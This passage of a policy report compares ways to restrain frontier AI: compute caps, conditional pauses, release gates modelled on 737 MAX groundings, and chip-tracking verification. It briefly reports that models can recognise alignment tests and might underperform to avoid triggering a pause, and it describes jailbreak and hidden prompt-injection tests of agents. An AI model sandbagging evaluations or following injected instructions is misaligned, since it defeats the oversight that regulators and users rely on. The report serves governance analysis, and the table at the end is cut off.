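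Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that much, and the 400-billion-parameter example would take 36 times the cap. Parties would also limit further training of a finished model, including one that predates the treaty, to 10²³ FLOP. Without this lower limit, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

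Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under supervision. Before starting, a developer would report its code, data and expected compute to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause. Developers would not need to report runs below 10²² FLOP. The technical body could also make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

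Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Arms control agreements have set similar caps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits on warships that forced the naval powers to scrap dozens.

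The treaty would also require each party to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, the party would have to bring these clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

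The limit of 16 H100s fits the limits on training. Running efficiently, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do training that should be supervised, but would take a long time to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues expect clusters this small to be hard to find, and a lower limit would make the search even harder.

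Under the draft, the treaty's governing council may also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Factories could replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but no country could stockpile enough chips to leave the treaty and train a dangerous model before anyone could respond.

The limits on research are the most contentious part. Parties would restrict research into making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across scattered chips, and designing better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, publish, teach or host. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

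Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that a compute cap would fail without such restrictions. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon. A government that expects slower progress would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to avoid one it considers distant.

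The draft also relies on an outdated assumption. It lets parties keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic reported that AI led about a quarter of its research and development. A treaty signed now would probably also have to restrict some uses of existing models, which is harder than restricting training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it.

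### What a compute cap misses

In September 2026, Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its model predicted unseen code as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4-Pro (the version that has been through pretraining only) with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. The training run used roughly 10²³ FLOP and cost about half a million dollars. A run ten times larger, which used about as much compute as the MIRI draft allows, outperformed every open-weight base model that Magic compared it with. These results measure only prediction, and a finished product needs further training, but the cap clearly allows more capable models now than it did when MIRI proposed it.

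The ban on research is meant to prevent this, and there is evidence that a cap alone could not. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, which is fewer than anyone could keep without registering under the MIRI draft.

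However, a cap may slow efficiency gains more than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs grow. The two findings are compatible, because researchers might discover a method on eight chips that is useful only on thousands. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss much of the benefit. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments behind the 88% figure used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the result depends on extrapolating the trend to 10²³.

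Better data also reduces the compute needed for training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better model recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold. The MIRI draft counts data curation and generation as training methods, but companies clean and organise text for many ordinary reasons, so officials would find this work much harder to police than the design of a new training algorithm.

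A compute cap without limits on research might delay a given capability by a year or two, depending on where governments set the cap, and they would have to keep lowering it. Lower caps would require monitoring smaller clusters, and the approach would fail if a single home computer could eventually train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. That applies to a halt lasting decades, but it may be too pessimistic for a slowdown meant only to gain time.

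Developers can also shift their effort to whatever an agreement leaves out. If it limits only pretraining, they can put more into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on pretraining alone would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

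Something similar happened after the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, and the naval powers then competed to build cruisers. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training is one way to address this problem. It does not cover the compute used to run a finished model for longer before it replies, which can also make the model more capable. Barnett suggests that if dangerous capabilities require a lot of this compute, they may be achievable only on large clusters that officials already monitor.

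### Pausing when a model can do too much

A conditional pause limits development by capability instead of compute. Developers continue until tests find a specified capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help, and then stop until they meet a safety condition. A plan by Cass-Beggs and others, included in the review of earlier proposals, would prohibit development past a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control measures exist.

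OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has proposed a version for companies. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should share perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and use it to inform common safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

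Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when methods improve. A loss threshold would have made no allowance for Magic's model using 50 times less compute. But loss still does not account for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns, and companies cannot easily compare their figures because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. An agreement would need a common test set that no developer had trained on.

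A company that wanted to train the 400-billion-parameter model could not start under the MIRI draft. Under a conditional pause, it could train and test the model, and would have to stop work on a successor only if the tests found the named ability. If the danger turned out to be further away than MIRI fears, the cap would have blocked useful models needlessly, while a conditional pause would have restricted very little. This makes it easier to persuade governments that want AI to help their economies develop to accept a conditional pause.

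Under a capability threshold, the dangerous model may already exist by the time training stops. Its weights might take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett doubts that a government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Parties would then have to control how people used the model as well as whether they trained another. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this risk. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast a model's general strength after pretraining, but such a forecast does not show which particular abilities will appear.

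The model may also recognise the tests. In work published in METR's *Notes*, three researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This does not show that models deliberately fail capability tests. Still, if a good score would trigger a pause, a model with goals of its own might have a reason to do badly, and a company that wanted to continue development would have a reason not to investigate closely.

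Governments could deal with this in part by requiring evidence that a model lacks the named ability. If testers could not rule the ability out, the pause would begin, so a suspiciously poor result would not help the developer. Governments could also set the threshold well below the level they feared. Loss also helps because developers measure it on the base model, before the training that teaches the model to carry out tasks, and because it is probably harder to fake.

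Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together than alone. Training compute is easy to calculate in advance, so a compute threshold can determine which projects need examination, and tests can then determine which of those must stop. The European rule already combines the two in a mild form, using compute to set a presumption that evidence about capabilities can overturn. An agreement could add a pause and set a much lower compute threshold, revising it every few months.

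### What Singapore, Australia and Indonesia would have to do

Singapore, Australia and Indonesia would lose little of their own work to a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would have to forbid foreign companies from doing such training in their data centres. They would also lose the new open-weight models that their engineers adapt, since developers elsewhere could no longer train large ones.

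The supervised band would affect them more directly. Suppose a team in Jakarta takes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on another 50 billion tokens to improve its Javanese. This would use 6 × 70 billion × 50 billion, or 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, about twice the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report. The team would have to open its code and data to the technical body and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve the work. If it used more than about 240 billion tokens, the training would be illegal. A looser agreement could avoid this by starting supervision at 10²⁴ FLOP, but that would give less warning of efficient newcomers such as Magic.

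All three countries would need new laws to create the register of chips. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would be enough to require registration, so the requirement would apply to university laboratories and banks as well as big data-centre operators. Chips in Singapore and on Batam could count as a single cluster if a fast enough connection linked them, although two governments would have to register them.

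A limit on chip production would be hardest on countries that have few AI chips so far. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing, Indonesia would have to buy its share from countries that already had far more. Singapore would also have to accept monitoring because it makes parts of the chips. The MIRI draft would monitor production of high-bandwidth memory, one of those parts, and the American company Micron began building a plant in Singapore in January 2025 to package it.

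Research limits would affect Singapore and Australia more than Indonesia, because their universities do more work on general AI methods. Each party would have to set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers, punish prohibited work and contain accidental discoveries. A lecturer in Melbourne could teach students to use AI for medical diagnosis but might break the law by teaching them a new way to train general-purpose models more cheaply.

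A conditional pause would require the least of Singapore, Australia and Indonesia at first. They could train, build and teach much as they do now until a test triggered the pause. They would then have to turn away any developer who wanted to move the paused work to, for example, Singapore or a data centre outside Sydney, based on a test that someone else had probably run.

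## Delaying release: shared tests and refusal of market access

Under a release gate, a developer can train a model freely but must wait for tests before anyone outside the company can use it. In an international version, the developer would submit the model to a public testing institute, probably in its home country, which would look for dangerous abilities and report on them. Other governments would accept the report or repeat some of the tests. Each could then admit the model to its market, ask for more time, refuse it, or allow a staged release, in which a few vetted users, such as security companies, get access before everyone else.

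No group of countries does all of this for AI, but countries have done something close to it for aircraft since the 1940s. In March 2019, many of them grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while the US regulator still allowed it to fly.

### How countries accept each other's aircraft

An airliner needs two kinds of approval. The regulator in the country where it was designed, which for a Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues a type certificate for the design. The country where the individual aircraft is registered then issues a certificate of airworthiness for it. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, other parties must recognise the certificate of airworthiness if the requirements behind it meet the convention's minimum standards. An aircraft registered in Indonesia can therefore land in Sydney without Australian engineers examining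 its design.

Indonesia can study an American design itself before registering the aircraft. But few regulators have enough engineers to repeat years of work, so they usually check the points that worry them and rely on the FAA for the rest. Article 9 of the convention also allows a state to close its airspace temporarily, with immediate effect, for public safety, if it treats the aircraft of all other states alike.

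The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

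| | Stopped flights | Allowed them again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 (airlines resumed in January 2023) |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | Late December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | 6 September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX 8, and The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* treated its order as a challenge to American authority over aviation. Britain and Australia normally followed the FAA, but this time they "broke convention" by ignoring it (Fortune, 2019). The FAA was still repeating that it saw no safety issue when the European regulator grounded the aircraft.

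PaxEx.Aero (2019) counted 93 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in China, 11 in Indonesia, 6 in Singapore and none in Australia, out of fewer than 400 worldwide. China and Indonesia grounded their own airlines' aircraft. Singapore and Australia went further and suspended all MAX flights in and out of their airports (Freed and Aravindan, 2019, *Singapore, Australia, China, Indonesia ground Boeing's 737 MAX 8 as concerns mount*). Australia's order therefore affected only foreign airlines.

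The importing countries needed nobody's permission to ban the MAX, or to keep the ban after the FAA had lifted its own. The European regulator reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself and allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning, which the FAA had not explicitly allowed. But none of these regulators could make Boeing fix MCAS. Boeing fixed it because it could not deliver any MAXs for 20 months, and the grounding directly cost it roughly US$20 billion. An order from Singapore alone would have put little pressure on Boeing. The FAA cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data when it grounded the MAX, so its decision was not simply a response to pressure.

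The same case shows the danger of relying on another country's tests. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it missed how dangerous MCAS was. Other regulators had largely relied on the FAA, so they approved the aircraft without catching the problem either.

The MCAS software could crash only the aircraft that carried it. Each had a registration number and had to land at an airport, so a country could remove nearly all the danger to people on its territory by closing its airports to them. Refusing an AI model protects a country much less. If Indonesia keeps out a model that is good at hacking, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a bank in Jakarta. AI developers also update their models every few weeks, whereas certifying an airliner takes years, and governments have no agreed minimum standards for AI on which to base a duty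 of recognition.

### Ten institutes and three joint tests

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. The institutes can test only models that companies choose to offer them or that anyone can download.

Singapore and Australia belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, set up in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Indonesia and China are not members. The network finished its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026.

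The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to find out how institutes in different countries can test models together. The first, in November 2024, was a small trial on one of Meta's open-weight models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Native speakers at the participating institutes judged whether the answers were acceptable.

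On average, the judges accepted about 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. In several languages, including Malay, the models sometimes warned the user but still gave some of the harmful instructions. Nobody tested Indonesian, a close relative of Malay, so the Indonesian government would still not know how well the safeguards work for most of its citizens.

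*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which two models acting as agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as producing a false identity. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The stronger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the weaker one in about 23%. These figures understate how safely both models behaved, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it.

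In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two other models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others. So two honest institutes could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they used different puzzles or tried each one only once. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time, a test with one attempt will miss the ability 70% of the time, while a test with ten attempts will miss it less than 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power).

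Testers also have to agree on who does the grading. Seah and colleagues had both humans and two AI models grade the agents, and the AI graders disagreed with the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient, so an institute that used them to save money would probably pass more models than one that used people.

Mutual recognition therefore needs a common procedure, including the number of attempts and the rules for borderline answers. Mutual recognition would also make a gate much faster. If ten institutes each took 30 days and worked one after another, a developer would wait 300 days. Instead, one institute could do the main tests while a second repeated a sample and the others tested their own languages, all within the same month. The repeated sample would give some protection against institutes passing on a mistake, as regulators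 did with the 737 MAX.

### Europe's duties and an American order

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal condition on release. The developer of a model that counts as a systemic risk must try to make it misbehave as part of assessing it, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can run its own evaluation, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Act mostly works after a model is on sale.

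The United States began with a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days focused on hacking and other threats to national security. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised the framework. The White House declined to publish the text, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Regulators in Singapore or Canberra can hardly recognise the results of tests whose content they do not know.

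On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department nevertheless used compulsion, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

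David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

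The order came early on Saturday morning for customers in Singapore, Jakarta and Sydney, without warning or a transition period. The think tank CEPA argues that it hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks, the threat the government wanted to reduce. The privacy association IAPP points out that Americans lost the models too, so the order hardly singled out foreigners. But foreign governments had no part in the decision and no way to appeal it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that other countries would learn not to build their future on American AI.

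OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the US government, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This was in practice a staged release, although the United States alone decided who got access first.

The June order shows that delaying or withdrawing a closed model is technically easy for the developer's home government. The withdrawal took hours, whereas grounding the 737 MAX took three days, even after hundreds of deaths. Deciding when to act is the difficult part. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about facts, and a second institute could have repeated the jailbreak within days and reported how much it helped an attacker. That report would have given foreign governments a reason to accept the withdrawal or object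 to it.

### What a release gate does not hold back

A rule that only delayed release by 60 days would still let an AI developer use its model privately during that time, perhaps with fewer customers competing for its chips. Boeing, by contrast, got no use from the 737 MAX while regulators grounded it. The delay could also widen the gap between what AI companies have and what outsiders know about. A rule meant to slow development would therefore have to apply before a developer uses a model internally, and outside testers would then need access to the company's own systems.

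Customers can also get around a national refusal. People in China use virtual private networks and resellers to reach American models that the developers do not offer there. An Indonesian company could buy access through a subsidiary in another country. Banks, hospitals and government offices would mostly obey a ban because they have licences and reputations to lose, but criminals would not. Governments can reduce this evasion by making developers check who their customers are, but a developer allowed to sell almost everywhere has little reason to check carefully.

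Open-weight models set a more definite limit. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

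Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 March and could release it that day, and an open-weight model of equal ability comes out 64 days later, on 4 May. A 60-day delay would hold the closed model until 30 April, so the public would get the ability about two months late. A 120-day delay would hold it until 29 June, but people could download the open-weight model from 4 May. The last eight weeks of the delay would therefore cost the developer sales without keeping the ability from anyone.

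The real limit is probably somewhat longer than 64 days. Raschka measures the gap from public releases, but open-weight developers learn partly from the closed models they can use, so withholding closed models would probably delay open-weight ones too. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The gap in the specific ability a government is worried about can also be larger or smaller than the gap on a single index.

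To delay access for longer than the gap, governments would have to test open-weight models before publication, and probably more strictly than closed ones, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. They could do this after a developer offers a model through its own servers but before it releases the weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Testers would have had 12 days to examine a model that Moonshot could still withdraw. Only the Chinese government could have made Moonshot wait longer. Singapore could forbid companies to host the model in its data centres, but other people would already have copies.

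### When refusal makes a developer wait

When a small country delays a model's release, the delay usually applies only in that country. Even the European Union, a large market, did not hold up the release of Google's chatbot Bard elsewhere. In May 2023 Google opened Bard in more than 180 countries but left out the EU, where it arrived in July after questions from the Irish privacy regulator.

Refusing market access can still change a product. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, and OpenAI added age checks and clearer privacy choices so that it could return. Indonesia took the same approach when it blocked Grok. But a company could make these changes cheaply, and postponing a release worldwide would cost it far more.

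Suppose tests last 30 days and a developer earns the same amount every day. If a group of countries only keeps the model out until the tests are finished, the developer loses 30 days of sales in those countries whether or not it releases the model elsewhere. It therefore has no reason to delay release elsewhere, however large the group is. To give it a reason, the countries have to threaten more, such as shutting out any company that releases a model anywhere before the tests are complete.

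If the developer waits, it loses 30 days of sales. If it goes ahead, it loses a share *s* of its sales for as long as the ban lasts. Waiting is cheaper only if the ban lasts longer than 30/*s* days. With each country's share of the world economy as a rough guide to its share of sales, the results are:

| Who refuses | Share of sales | Ban needed to justify a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.5% | About 16 years |
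| Singapore, Australia and Indonesia | 3% | Nearly 3 years |
| All members of the testing network except the United States | 30% | 100 days |

The real figures would differ, since Singapore buys more AI than its size suggests and a developer that waits may also lose customers to a rival. But a model is out of date within a year, so a three-year ban on one model is an empty threat. To give the ban force, the countries would have to exclude the company's later models as well, which would hurt their own businesses. A 100-day ban is believable, although the countries would have to keep to it while their companies complained that competitors in America had the new model.

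Singapore, Australia and Indonesia would therefore gain much more from joining a large group's refusal than from refusing as a group of three. They could also contribute language testing that the larger members lack. Singapore's institute has already run tests in ten languages for the network, and an Indonesian institute could find failures in Indonesian or Javanese that testers in London would miss. If members agreed in advance to suspend a model everywhere after a confirmed finding by any one of them, a failure found in Indonesia could delay the model's release in France and Japan.

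Even a large group would have less power over a developer that gives its weights away. Moonshot could still lose sales, since it charges for access to Kimi on its own servers. But *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 was so high after its release in July that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within three days. A company with more customers than it can serve may not worry much about losing some.

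## Checking that others comply

A government that restrains its own AI developers wants to know that other governments are restraining theirs. Parties to an agreement find this out through verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked since the 1960s that countries with nuclear material are not turning it into weapons, and most plans for verifying AI agreements borrow from its methods.

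### What nuclear inspectors check

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers must put all its nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Each of these countries first declares how much material it has, where it keeps it and how its nuclear facilities are laid out.

Each facility then keeps accounts of its material. Suppose a plutonium store opens the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 30. It should now hold 110, so if the operator can find only 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a single gap of half a kilogram is not a great concern. But at a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of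 1% comes to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. Laboratories then analyse the samples. In 1992, this analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, although it had declared doing so only once. The agency's director general reports such findings to its board of governors, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

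These checks work best for material that a country has declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they already visited regularly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, partly blame the agency's reliance on mechanical checks of declared facilities for the earlier failure to detect the programme.

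The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement under which a country must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel, its factories for equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of that equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces to collect traces of enriched uranium. The agency then compares all this with trade records, satellite images and information from other governments to see whether the country's nuclear activities make sense as a whole. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline to join.

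The work that nuclear safeguards require of a country depends on its nuclear activities. Australia mines uranium and runs a research reactor in Sydney, and in 1997 it became the first country to bring an Additional Protocol into force. It sells uranium only to countries that accept safeguards on it, and it tracks the material through their plants. Indonesia has no nuclear power station but has three research reactors, so it must account for their fuel and admit inspectors. Singapore has no reactor and hardly any nuclear material, so a "small quantities protocol" exempts it from most of the routine accounting. Its main responsibility is its port, because equipment for another country's nuclear programme could pass through it.

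An AI agreement could likewise base each country's duties on what it does with chips. Singapore would then have some of the heaviest duties, because it both hosts data centres and trades in the servers they use.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

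The Soviet government helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

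From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Their objection was reasonable, because the same tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a single vial is enough to start a new stockpile.

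AI resembles both nuclear and biological technology. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. After training, anyone with access to the model's weights can copy them as easily as a laboratory can grow more bacteria. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines how each of the nuclear agency's methods might apply to AI. Chips are the closest equivalent of nuclear material, so most verification proposals start with them.

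### Following the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors need to know that a developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that its data centres did no large undeclared jobs, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so excellent records from known data centres are of little use if a country can easily hide another one.

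Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks. They regard satellite images and public records only as useful extras, because a determined state could get around them.

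Sales records are the easiest place to begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could therefore count new chips at the source. Older chips are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million might still be missing.

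It is also hard to tell where a chip is from its owner's name. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because companies use Singapore to handle invoices. After the first sale, chips can pass through many small resellers, and a buyer can forge documents or hide behind a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as fairly well established but low in effectiveness.

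Newer chips have features that can help verify their location. Each has a secret key that can prove its identity, so a trusted server at a known place can send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server, because delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away.

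The test can easily show that a chip is not in China, because the nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and that distance adds at least 20 milliseconds to a signal's round trip. But Batam, in Indonesia, is only about 20 kilometres away and adds 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary equipment delays could hide. The test could therefore confirm that a chip is still near Singapore without showing which government is responsible for it.

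Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny for the industry. They rate the method as new but highly effective. Its main weaknesses are that chips in a warehouse or on a ship cannot respond, and that someone could tamper with the servers or the network.

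A cruder check is to ask owners to send back specific chips, chosen at random, within a day or two. If an owner has diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 29 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing (1 − 0.9²⁹). If it has diverted 1%, inspectors need to request about 300 chips for the same chance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Owners would probably complain, although data centres already replace faulty chips routinely.

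### Looking for data centres

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and switch on a few servers to see whether they work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and shows only what is there on the day. The paper lists such visits alongside the nuclear agency's inspections.

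An owner can also deceive inspectors during a visit. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group filled a facility with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, now that AI can generate convincing live footage.

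Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. How hard it is to find an undeclared data centre depends on its size, which a short calculation can estimate. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Europe presumes systemic risk, in 90 days. A chip like the H100 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

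10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200 chips.

Including the rest of the server and the cooling, each chip draws a little over a kilowatt, so the cluster needs about 4 megawatts.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Chips needed for a year |
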